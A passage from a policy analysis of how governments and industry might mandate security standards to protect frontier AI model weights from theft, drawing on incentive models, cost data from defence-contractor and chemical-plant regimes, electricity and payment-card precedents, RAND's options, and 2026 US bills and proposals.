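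If every rival had to take the same measures, this penalty would disappear. But the company's spending would return only to $69 million, because it would still count only its own losses. An agreement among developers could therefore remove the penalty and still leave spending far below the $263 million that is best for the public. To spend more than that agreement requires, developers would have to pay for security that mainly benefits outsiders.

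A mandated baseline removes the cost disadvantage of security only up to the level it requires, so a developer that goes beyond it still pays more than its rivals. It also doesn't help against rivals it doesn't cover. If the baseline were a condition of defence contracts, for example, a contractor would still be at a disadvantage against developers that sell only to the public.

### When a stricter standard makes a company less secure

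A regulator can check some controls much more easily than others. It can inspect a login system's settings, but it can't easily measure how carefully the night shift reviews security alerts. *Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security* (Lee, Geng and Raghunathan, 2016) shows mathematically that raising the standard for the control a regulator can check may reduce a company's overall security.

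Their result depends on how the two controls fit together. Lee (2017) explains this more plainly in *Security Standardization for Social Welfare in the Presence of Unverifiable Control*. The controls may be layers on one route, so that a thief has to get past both, or they may guard separate routes, so that a thief needs to defeat only one.

With two layers of security, the controls partly substitute for each other. If the law strengthens the first layer, fewer attacks reach the second, so the company gains less from the second layer and spends less on it. Compliance may also reduce what the company has to pay after a breach, because it can tell a court that it met the official standard, and this gives it another reason to spend less.

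Suppose a developer faces one serious attack, and a successful theft would cost it $1 billion in legal liability. Every $14 million it spends on the unchecked layer halves the chance that the attack gets past that layer. On the checked layer, the developer does only what the law requires. The table gives the results for two standards, again with invented numbers.

| Attacks the checked layer must stop | Share of liability left to the company | Spending on the unchecked layer | Chance that the attack succeeds |
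|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | $74 million | 2.0% |
| 80% | 100% | $46 million | 2.0% |
| 20% | 90% | $72 million | 2.2% |
| 80% | 60% | $36 million | 3.4% |

Without a reduction in liability, the company cuts its own spending just enough to cancel the benefit of the stricter standard. The stricter standard raises the chance of theft by half if liability is reduced. In this example, tightening the standard further helps only once the checked layer must stop more than about 96% of attacks, because by then the company has stopped spending on the other layer and has nothing left to cut.

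When two controls protect separate routes into a system, requiring one usually gives the company more reason to adopt the other, because securing one route does little good while the other is open. The proofs in the *Electronic Companion to “Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security”* imply that a stricter standard can reduce security in this case only if compliance excuses the company from more than half of its liability.

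Thieves have many routes to model weights, and each route needs several layers of protection. A strict rule on two-person approval might make a company less careful about watching the people who approve. But it might also make guarding a forgotten backup more worthwhile, since the main copy would be harder to reach.

Lee and colleagues modelled a single company. Their result shows how incentives can make a standard backfire, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens. It suggests two precautions. Regulators can use mock thefts, which test all the layers of security together and would reveal if a company had relaxed the one nobody inspects. Lawmakers can also avoid promising companies that compliance will protect them from lawsuits, since Lee and colleagues found that, under the best standard a regulator could set, both security and social welfare were higher when the company bore more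 of the liability.

Liability alone may not produce the right spending either. *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2015) studied a software seller and customers who could also protect themselves. A seller liable for all the damage spent too little on deterring attacks and too much on limiting the damage. A minimum standard combined with partial liability worked better. The argument for partial liability is weaker for stolen weights, because outsiders have few ways to protect a developer's servers and a developer can do little to limit the damage once a thief has a copy.

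### What the Pentagon expects contractors to pay

CMMC is the Pentagon's programme for certifying contractors' security. The Pentagon expected each yearly self-assessment at the lowest level to cost a small company nearly $6,000 and a larger one about $4,000, according to DefenseScoop. Small companies may pay more partly because, as the Pentagon assumed, they tend to hire outside firms to run their computer systems.

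The costs rise steeply at Level 2, which covers more sensitive information. The compliance company Lazarus Alliance reproduces official estimates for small companies of $37,196 for a self-assessment and $104,670 for outside certification, each needed every three years.

These figures cover only the cost of checking the protections, not of building them. The Department of Defense (2024) left out the cost of implementing the controls at Levels 1 and 2 because earlier rules already required them, with a deadline of the end of 2017 for Level 2. But auditors found in 2019 that many contractors applied the required controls inconsistently, and a company that had not fully implemented them would face a much larger bill. *Impact of CMMC Options for DIB Contractors*, a white paper on the programme, puts the cost of preparing for Level 2 at $40,000 to more than $250,000.

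The Pentagon changed the programme after companies complained about the cost. The first version, in 2020, drew 750 comments, and the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, raised similar concerns. The revised programme has three levels instead of five, lets more companies assess themselves, and drops the requirements that went beyond existing government standards. Commenters also said the original cost estimates were too low, so the Pentagon added preparation time and the cost of consultants to the estimates.

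### What the chemical plants paid

The government overestimated the cost of the chemical-plant programme. CISA's 2020 *CFATS Retrospective Analysis* compared the 2007 forecast with ten years of data and concluded that the actual cost was 83% lower. The table gives the amounts in 2017 dollars, with later costs discounted at 7% a year.

| Type of cost over ten years | Forecast in 2007 | Later estimate |
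|---|---|---|
| Security measures, such as fences and alarms | $6,126 million | $112 million |
| Labour of site security officers | $2,322 million | $953 million |
| Personnel and readiness | $977 million | $458 million |
| Registration, risk assessments and security plans | $401 million | $115 million |
| Record-keeping and other activities | $12 million | $45 million |
| Total | $9,838 million | $1,682 million |

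The difference arose partly because the programme covered 3,216 sites instead of the expected 5,000, but mainly because sites needed to buy far less equipment than expected. Many already had fences and intrusion alarms, and the outcome-based rules let the others choose cheaper measures than officials had assumed. Officials had also made their estimate without historical data and, as CISA explained when it released the analysis, under a six-month deadline from Congress.

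The true saving may have been smaller. CISA could not tell whether some sites had installed equipment early because they expected the rules, in which case the programme caused that spending. The analysis also excluded the government's own spending, and the blog Chemical Facility Security News argued that it had missed some of the industry's costs.

Staff were the largest expense. Security officers' labour made up 57% of the later estimate, compared with 7% for equipment.

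The average ten-year cost for the highest-risk chemical sites was about $1.4 million, or roughly $140,000 a year. Frontier developers, like the chemical sites, would probably already have much of what a basic baseline required. This does not apply to SL5, because no existing site has the protections it calls for.

### What the highest levels might cost

The laws now in force require very different kinds of spending. California's law should cost little beyond staff time for a company that already follows its own framework. The EU's duty of "adequate" protection could cost much more, depending on how the AI Office interprets it. Mitch and colleagues expected government-enforced standards to provide the most security and place the heaviest burden on industry, but they gave no cost figures to support these judgements.

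Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions in funding". This is the cost of building highly secure AI data centres, and Nevo does not separate out the extra cost of securing a data centre that a company was going to build anyway.

Whether developers can afford such sums depends greatly on their size. Alphabet reported revenue of about $350 billion and capital spending of about $52.5 billion in 2024. The $263 million from the invented example would have been 0.5% of that capital spending, and even $20 billion for an SL5 facility would have been less than half. For a developer just above California's revenue threshold of $500 million, $263 million is more than half of a year's revenue, and $20 billion is about 40 years' worth.

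Slower work could be the largest cost of security for an AI developer, but the official estimates for contractors and chemical plants do not list it separately. If a company spends $4 billion a year on research and new restrictions make its researchers 5% less productive, it loses $200 million worth of research a year. That is nearly three times what the company in the first example would choose to spend on security. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost of its pauses after the Hugging Face breach.

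Developers can avoid some of this cost. Nevo proposes building the tools for SL5 now, without committing to use all of them, so that developers could raise their protection quickly if a model needed it. This preparation takes money and engineers, but it doesn't slow research until a developer turns the restrictions on.

### Do mandates shut out small firms?

Opponents of mandates often argue that large companies can absorb the cost while small ones can't. The CMMC figures support this. A certification that costs $104,670 every three years takes up about 3.5% of revenue at a company that earns $1 million a year, but only 0.007% at one that earns $500 million.

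Large companies may also have paid for the required controls already. A chemical plant that already had a fence faced no new cost when the rules required one, while a new competitor would have had to build one. Established AI developers could therefore gain from a mandate that closely matches what they already do, which gives them some reason to lobby for it.

The Pentagon tried to protect small companies by phasing in its rules. BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality* gives estimates of 1,104 affected small entities in the first year and 229,818 by the fourth. Far fewer small companies develop frontier AI. Training costs such as the $78 million RAND cited for GPT-4 suggest that a company able to train such models can usually afford more security than a typical defence subcontractor.

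Revenue thresholds like those in California and New York spare small developers almost all of the cost, but they also exempt a start-up with rich investors, few customers and a dangerous model. Thieves would have good reason to target that start-up over its better-guarded competitors.

A threshold based on the model's abilities would close this gap but bring back the problem of cost. Small developers could share protections they could not afford alone. Nevo suggests small government pilot facilities that could provide emergency hosting for models found, after training, to need strong protection. A start-up could use such a facility, or rent space in a secure commercial data centre, for much less than the cost of building one. Until such facilities exist, a law requiring SL4 or SL5 for every capable model could drive small developers out of frontier research.

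### Do mandates help foreign rivals?

Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could harm American competitiveness. If American developers had to slow their research while Chinese ones did not, the Chinese companies would gain time. But a theft would also give them time, so the question is whether slower American research or a theft would help them more.

Suppose a foreign rival is six months behind, and stealing the weights would let it catch up at once. In the first example, raising spending from $69 million to $263 million cuts the chance of theft by about three percentage points. If that reduction applies each year, the extra security preserves an average of about six days of lead a year. If the same measures slow research by 5%, the developer loses about 18 days of lead a year. The mandate would then help the rival, even though it prevented some thefts.

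The answer reverses if theft is likely. If better security cut the yearly chance of theft from 50% to 20%, it would save about 55 days of lead on average, three times the lead lost to the slowdown. RAND's estimate of how often leading states mount standard operations makes a high chance of theft plausible for a developer without SL4 protections, but nobody has published enough evidence to establish what the chance is.

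This comparison leaves out harms unrelated to the race, such as a criminal group's use of a stolen model. It also treats all security measures as slowing research. A hardware limit on data leaving a server may hardly affect researchers, while strict compartmentalisation affects them every day. The worry about foreign rivals is therefore a much better argument against some controls than against a baseline in general.

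A law that applied to every developer selling in a large market would burden both domestic and foreign companies. But it would not slow a foreign company that stayed out of that market or a military laboratory that sells nothing.

### Who should pay

A government can use a subsidy or a mandate to get the same protection, but the two put the cost on different people. In the first example, the company counts only a tenth of the total harm. If taxpayers paid 90 cents of every dollar it spent on security, it would choose to spend $263 million. Taxpayers would pay $237 million of that and the company $26 million, less than half of the $69 million it would have spent without the subsidy. A mandate to spend the same $263 million would leave the company with the whole bill, though it might pass some of it on to customers.

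Making the company liable for all the harm would in theory give it the same incentive, but victims might be unable to prove that an attacker had used a particular stolen model. A young company could also go bankrupt long before paying $20 billion in damages.

The case for making the developer pay for ordinary controls is strong. The developer profits from the model, knows which measures are cheapest, and already has reasons to protect the weights. A generous subsidy would mostly replace money it would have spent anyway.

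The case for public money is stronger at SL5, where much of the benefit is national security and companies would probably need government help anyway. Nevo proposes that the Defense or Energy Department lead the construction of full-scale facilities, which the government would own and run in partnership with companies, as it does its national laboratories. As the owner, the government could set the security rules directly. But taxpayers would bear the loss if an expensive site proved unsuitable for the next generation of models, so Nevo recommends testing the design in small pilot facilities first.

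## Arrangements that combine industry standards with government force

American electricity companies write their own security rules, and a federal agency makes them binding. Shops that take card payments follow an industry standard because their contracts require it. In both cases, the industry drafts the rules and a body with power over individual companies enforces them. Several proposals for AI now borrow parts of these arrangements.

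### How voluntary rules for electricity became law

In 1965 a power failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. Utilities share electricity over connected lines, so a fault at one company can spread to its neighbours. The US government recommended voluntary reliability measures, and the industry set up a body to write them, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). But NERC could not force companies to comply, and Mitch and colleagues report that some did not fully follow its standards.

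On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees. A software fault had disabled the local utility's alarms, so its operators did not react in time, and the failure spread until about 50 million people in the US and Canada lost power. A joint US-Canadian investigation found that companies had broken NERC's voluntary rules and recommended making such rules mandatory. NERC had asked Congress for legal powers, which it got in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The first enforceable reliability standards took effect in June 2007, and federal regulators approved the first mandatory cybersecurity standards in January 2008.

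Under the 2005 law, NERC still drafts the standards. A team of specialists writes the text, and utilities, large customers and other interested groups vote on it. A standard needs a two-thirds majority, weighted by sector. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then approves the standard or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, but it cannot write one itself.

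Under NERC's supervision, six regional bodies audit the companies and propose fines, which NERC and FERC can review. FERC can also investigate and fine companies directly. The law capped fines at $1 million a day for each violation, and the cap has since risen with inflation. NERC's budget comes from a levy on companies that supply electricity, which largely pass it on to their customers. Unlike AI developers, utilities with regulated prices can also ask their regulators to let them recover the cost of security from customers, which makes them less likely to resist new rules.

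In 2019 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the electricity standards did not fully address NIST's cybersecurity framework. It also criticised the size thresholds that determine which facilities must meet the full set of requirements, because the analysis behind them had not considered a coordinated attack on several smaller sites in different places.

Mitch and colleagues cite the gap between the two texts as a sign that industry-led standards may be less strict than federal ones. But FERC had approved the industry standards, so government review had not closed the gap. GAO compared documents, so its findings do not show how much easier the gap made attacks on the grid.

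The 2005 law gave NERC the power to enforce its rules, but left the regulated companies with great influence over how strict those rules would be. A similar law for AI could let the regulator write its own rule if the industry submitted a weak draft or missed a deadline. The regulator would need this power more than FERC does, because a handful of companies would dominate the industry's vote on standards.

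Utilities also had a self-interested reason to want the law, since a careless neighbouring utility could black out their customers. AI developers depend on one another much less. If a spy steals one developer's model weights, other developers' servers keep running, though the theft may bring stricter rules for the whole industry or create a new rival.

### How card networks made shops comply

Visa, Mastercard and other card networks once ran separate security programmes. In December 2004 they agreed on a common Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and in 2006 five networks founded a council to maintain it. The standard has 12 requirements grouped under six goals.

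The network enforces the standard through its contract with the shop's bank, which in turn has a contract with the shop. If a shop loses card data and has not followed the standard, the network can penalise the bank, which passes the cost on to the shop. The bank can also stop processing the shop's card payments. No federal statute requires any of this, although Nevada later wrote the standard into state law. Shops pay for the security measures and the outside checks.

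The networks could impose these terms because few shops can survive without taking cards. Their contracts already reached every shop through its bank, so they needed no new authority. Fraud cost banks money and made people less willing to use cards, which gave the networks a reason to insist on better security.

But a standard enforced by contract mainly protects whoever wrote the contract. The card standard covers payment data but little of a shop's other sensitive information. Shops also choose and pay the firms that scan their websites, and these scanners were lenient in the experiment with the faulty online shop. The card networks can detect many failures because stolen cards soon produce fraudulent payments that a bank can trace to a particular shop. A state that steals model weights, however, may never use them in a way that reveals the theft.

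### Whether anyone could play this role in AI

Cloud providers most closely resemble the card networks. Many developers rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose contracts could require specific security controls. The provider runs the building and the servers, so it could check some of these controls itself. However, all three also develop AI models and have invested in, or sell services to, other developers. A provider that enforced strict terms would risk losing one of its largest customers, while most of the harm from stolen weights would fall on other people. The contracts would not cover developers that own their data centres.

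Chip suppliers also have influence over those developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia decided to require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. This shows that a supplier can impose conditions on its customers. But Nvidia acted while Congress was investigating its sales to China and considering stricter export laws, and the condition helps prevent chip smuggling rather than the theft of model weights. Google depends on Nvidia less than its competitors do because it designs its own chips.

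An insurer can refuse to cover a developer without certain controls, and it loses money if those controls fail. But too few thefts of weights are known for insurers to estimate the risk, and large developers can do without insurance. An insurer also has a financial stake only in the losses it covers. In the invented example of a $20 billion theft, a policy on the developer's own loss would give the insurer a stake in only a tenth of the harm.

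Large business customers could also demand better security, but they mostly care about protecting their own data and keeping the service running. They would suffer little directly if a foreign state copied the weights. The federal government is the exception because it both buys AI and wants to stop foreign spies. But a developer can remain at the frontier without federal contracts, as Anthropic has shown since the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk.

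None of these parties has both the card networks' reach and a strong interest in preventing theft, but a group of them could come closer. If all the main cloud providers required the same controls, a developer could not avoid those controls by switching providers, though the providers would have to ensure that their agreement complied with competition law.

### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to improve security at frontier developers. They drew on case studies of American security regimes, published literature, and 17 interviews from January to March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The interviews focused on which controls developers found hardest to introduce and how the government could help. Some federal experts were reluctant to take part during the change of administration, and relatively few interviewees worked at AI developers.

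The table summarises the options and the ratings that Mitch and colleagues gave them. They rated how well each option minimises the burden on industry, but the last column reverses that rating, so "high" means a heavy burden.

| Option | Who runs it | Who checks companies | Strongest penalty | Security | Compliance | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | Inspectors and government penetration testers | Suspension of operations | High | High | High |
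| Authorisation for federal use | A branch of the existing federal programme for approving cloud services | Outside assessors | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | An industry consortium with committees for standards, disputes and compliance | Outside assessors | Public loss of the certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Companies, with government help on particular problems | No required checks | None | Low | Low | Low |

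Under the first option, developers of high-risk models would register them and submit security plans, and the most dangerous models would need protection against foreign states. The second would apply only to developers that want to sell to the government. Some companies would choose not to sell to the government if the requirements were too strict, so Mitch and colleagues expect this option to provide weaker protection than the first.

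Industry certification faces the same problem in a worse form, because a company loses only some reputation by refusing to join. Its advantage is that developers, who know which measures would work on their systems, would help write the rules and might then follow them more willingly. With voluntary collaboration, the government could share intelligence about attackers, help vet staff and test companies' defences, but developers could decline.

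The ratings are Mitch and colleagues' judgements about regimes that do not yet exist. Their "high" rating for compliance under government-enforced standards assumes a regulator with enough money and expert staff. Some legal regimes in their case studies, such as the one for American health data, fell far short of this.

NERC's arrangement matches none of the four options, although Mitch and colleagues describe it as a hybrid in their case studies and say their list is not exhaustive. A hybrid for AI might get better technical advice than a purely government standard, and it would have far more force than an industry certificate. A body like the SL5 task force could write the first draft, since its technical group already includes engineers from frontier developers. A federal agency would then approve and enforce the standard.

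The case studies give a reason to be cautious about letting industry lead. Industry-led regimes developed for electricity and payment cards, where one company's failure directly hurt the others, while governments led on nuclear and chemical plants, where a failure could be catastrophic for outsiders. The theft of model weights looks more like the nuclear and chemical cases. Mitch and colleagues therefore suggest that policymakers who expect frontier AI to pose catastrophic risks may have good reason to choose government-led rules, while those who expect milder risks may prefer a lighter arrangement.

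### Proposals that rely on voluntary standards

In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill close to RAND's fourth option. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security. It would also give the centre a permanent legal basis, which it lacks, and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. Large developers would have to report serious safety incidents, but would not have to follow the security standards.

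*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, cites NIST in support of voluntary standards and praises the agency for writing its guidance with companies, revising it continuously and keeping it flexible. Companies are usually eager to adopt this guidance, so a voluntary standard can spread across an industry without the rigidity of a regulation.

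NIST's record only partly supports this, because the agency has made small changes to its main catalogue of security controls quickly but has taken years to complete full revisions. Companies are also less eager to adopt costly measures that mainly benefit others.

The think tank was commenting on a plan by Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which would have NIST write standards for models capable of catastrophic harm. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that independent auditors would verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release such models. If developers must pass that audit, the plan would be close to government-enforced standards, even though NIST normally issues only voluntary guidance.

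### Proposals for licensed assessors and government review

A month after their draft, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the Frontier Act, which relies much more on legal force. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, developers would face audits and assessments that depend on their revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license independent organisations to conduct them. If a company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its AI development.

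Licensing lets the government exclude incompetent assessors, but it does not remove the conflict of interest if developers pay them. A different bill in October would have allowed AI companies to pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی* from the Iranian agency Mehr News, which cited Reuters. That condition prevents a company from openly buying a good result, but an evaluator could still hope that a favourable report will win next year's contract.

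Under the October bill, evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would have to ask a judge to halt the model. The judge could halt it only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or injury to more than 50 people. Poor security for a model's weights might not meet this test, because the government would have to predict a theft and show that serious harm would soon follow.

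Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 18 September. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the bill would require developers to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine powerful models before release for abilities useful in cyberattacks or in making biological, chemical or radiological weapons. This could identify the models that most need protection, but the bill would not require their developers to guard the weights better.

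Senators have also discussed a general duty of care. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it takes reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send in government auditors. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". Unless Congress or the Commerce Department added a standard defining the term, such a duty would leave much the same uncertainty as the EU's requirement of "adequate" protection.

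### Proposals for government-written standards

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, contains one of the strongest proposals for a mandated baseline. Under the proposal, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each. This approach is based on how the United States already classifies nuclear hazards and laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

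Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether the safeguards protected each model from theft and misuse. They would be a government version of the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, but would not need the company's permission to stay. Officials supervise large banks and nuclear plants in a similar way.

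The agencies would have six months to publish the hazard levels and a plan to implement them. The EU's independent experts took nine months to write their chapter on safety and security, and they needed agreement from fewer agencies. RAND's security levels would give the agencies a starting point, but the experts RAND consulted disagreed about SL4 and SL5, which would matter most for the most dangerous models. The paper contains no timetable for revising the hazard levels after they are published.

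Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, likewise wants the government to have the final say. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and more than 15 other organisations asked Senate leaders to empower the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers have expertise the government needs, but objects to letting anyone who benefits from weak oversight write the rules. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments over the past two years.

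ARI argues that the market for independent AI assurance barely exists, so the government must check developers' security itself at first. Private assessors could gradually take over, with government approval, but the government would always keep the power to act if they failed. This approach avoids relying on firms that may not be ready, but it would require the government to recruit scarce specialists immediately, which American regulators have often struggled to do.

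ARI also opposes any rule that would protect companies from liability simply for complying with the standard, and the model by Lee and colleagues supports that position.

California may act first. On 18 November a panel of four experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with reference to national and international standards. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that developers would also need independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state's current law lets each developer write its own security framework.

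The panel addressed the conflict of interest that affected payment card scans. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The panel recommended that California license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and consider having officials assign auditors to companies. Auditors would have less reason to please a developer that could not choose them, though they might still hope for a job there.

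In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) propose action by the president instead of Congress. They argue that the federal government must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. A president can act much faster than Congress, but a successor can also undo those actions quickly, as happened with the Biden administration's export rule on model weights.

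### The sprint toward SL5

Nevo proposes that the government build what developers would need to reach SL5, whether or not a law requires them to use it. The National Security Council and the White House's science office would coordinate the work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that critical programs behave as intended. The NSA and CISA would help developers search their code for weaknesses, and the Commerce Department would trace the suppliers of the developers' hardware and software.

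Other parts of the plan use powers and knowledge that no company has. CISA and the Defense Department's vetting agency would develop ways to screen staff with access to sensitive systems, which might require changes to employment law. The intelligence agencies would look for foreign plots against AI developers and give some company staff clearance to read the results.

Every three months, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems as a foreign state might. The agencies would use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and the login details of a hypothetical rogue employee. Companies would have to repair critical weaknesses quickly.

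Nevo's plan does not by itself create a baseline. Government agencies could use the tools on AI systems they acquire, and officials could later require companies to adopt the tools, reward those that do, or leave the choice to them. The plan would therefore fit any of RAND's four options. A mandate to reach SL5 would achieve little without something like this plan, because companies cannot buy many of the necessary protections today. But if the government built the tools and left adoption voluntary, developers would still have the incentives to underspend that Nevo describes.

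### Who would write, check and pay

| Proposal | Who would write and update the rules | Who would check | Who would pay for the checks | Closest RAND option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary NIST standards | NIST, with companies | Companies themselves | Companies | Voluntary collaboration |
| SL5 sprint | Agencies would develop tools and guidelines | Government attack teams | Taxpayers | Voluntary collaboration, unless a law required adoption |
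| American AI Security Act | No rules on guarding weights, as Mills describes it | NSA, for models' abilities only | Probably taxpayers | None |
| California panel | The state, referring to outside standards | Licensed auditors, possibly assigned by the state | Companies, through audit fees | Government-enforced standards |
| ARI | Government, with advice from developers | Government first, approved private firms later | Not specified | Government-enforced standards |
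| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies | Federal examiners inside companies | Not specified | Government-enforced standards |

These proposals are much clearer about who should write a rule than about who should update it. NIST and the electricity industry have permanent staff who revise standards. A new AI regulator would need such staff too, along with the power to order urgent changes between full revisions.

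Few of the plans cover funding in detail. California's panel would add a surcharge to audit fees, but would spend the proceeds on CalCompute, a public computing service, rather than on security inspections. A levy on developers, like the one on electricity suppliers, could fund a regulator without letting any company choose its inspector. If 15 developers shared the $100 million a year that the June draft would authorise for the federal centre, each would pay about $6.7 million on average. That amount would be negligible for Alphabet but more than 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, so a levy would probably have to rise with revenue.

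### What the companies and the White House want

OpenAI now supports a legal duty to secure AI systems. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published by the company, calls on governments to impose this duty on developers, hosting services, businesses that offer AI products, and users, for the systems each controls. Covering hosting services is important because they may run copies of a model on their own servers, which a rule for developers alone would miss. OpenAI wants governments to start with safeguards that already have consensus and strengthen them over time. That would make a first law easier to pass, but the experts' consensus on RAND's levels covers only SL1 and SL2.

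Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed more specific restrictions. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, they include mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and independent testing backed by government power to block unsafe models. Outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The wait could give a security team time to strengthen protections, but only if the law also required the company to protect the model during that period.

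Anthropic's position has changed considerably since it offered lawmakers a transparency framework with no security measures. Both companies have a commercial reason to support a law, because it would also apply to competitors who might otherwise save money by neglecting security. NERC asked Congress for enforcement powers when some utilities ignored its rules. But supporting legislation in general does not commit a company to accepting strict standards. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that it is unclear how much oversight AI companies would tolerate.

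President Trump favours what he calls "self-policing", and his June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing. In September he told reporters that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. When AI executives asked for a slower pace, he replied that strong regulation would bankrupt their industry.

His administration has nevertheless intervened in particular releases. It temporarily restricted Anthropic's models in June and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, which ARI describes as a de facto licensing scheme. Conner (2026) describes it similarly in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* and points out that the administration's framework was still not public in mid-October. Under such a system, a company can be subject to government force without knowing in advance what security it must have, and outsiders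 cannot tell whether officials treat competitors equally.

### What Congress might pass

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities from January at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. Trahan is rewriting the Frontier Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

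A bill normally needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks these votes would be hard to get for a strong general law on AI, but that a measure against the theft of model weights might attract 70 or more senators. Lawmakers could also add the measure to a bill that Congress has to pass, as they did with the AI security standards in the defence act for 2026.

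Wiblin suggests that Congress could bar companies from training more powerful models until they can stop foreign states from stealing their weights. Lawmakers would then have to decide how much protection is enough. On 4 December the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm the report. If the report is right, a law requiring SL4 would stop both companies from training more powerful models until they improved their security.
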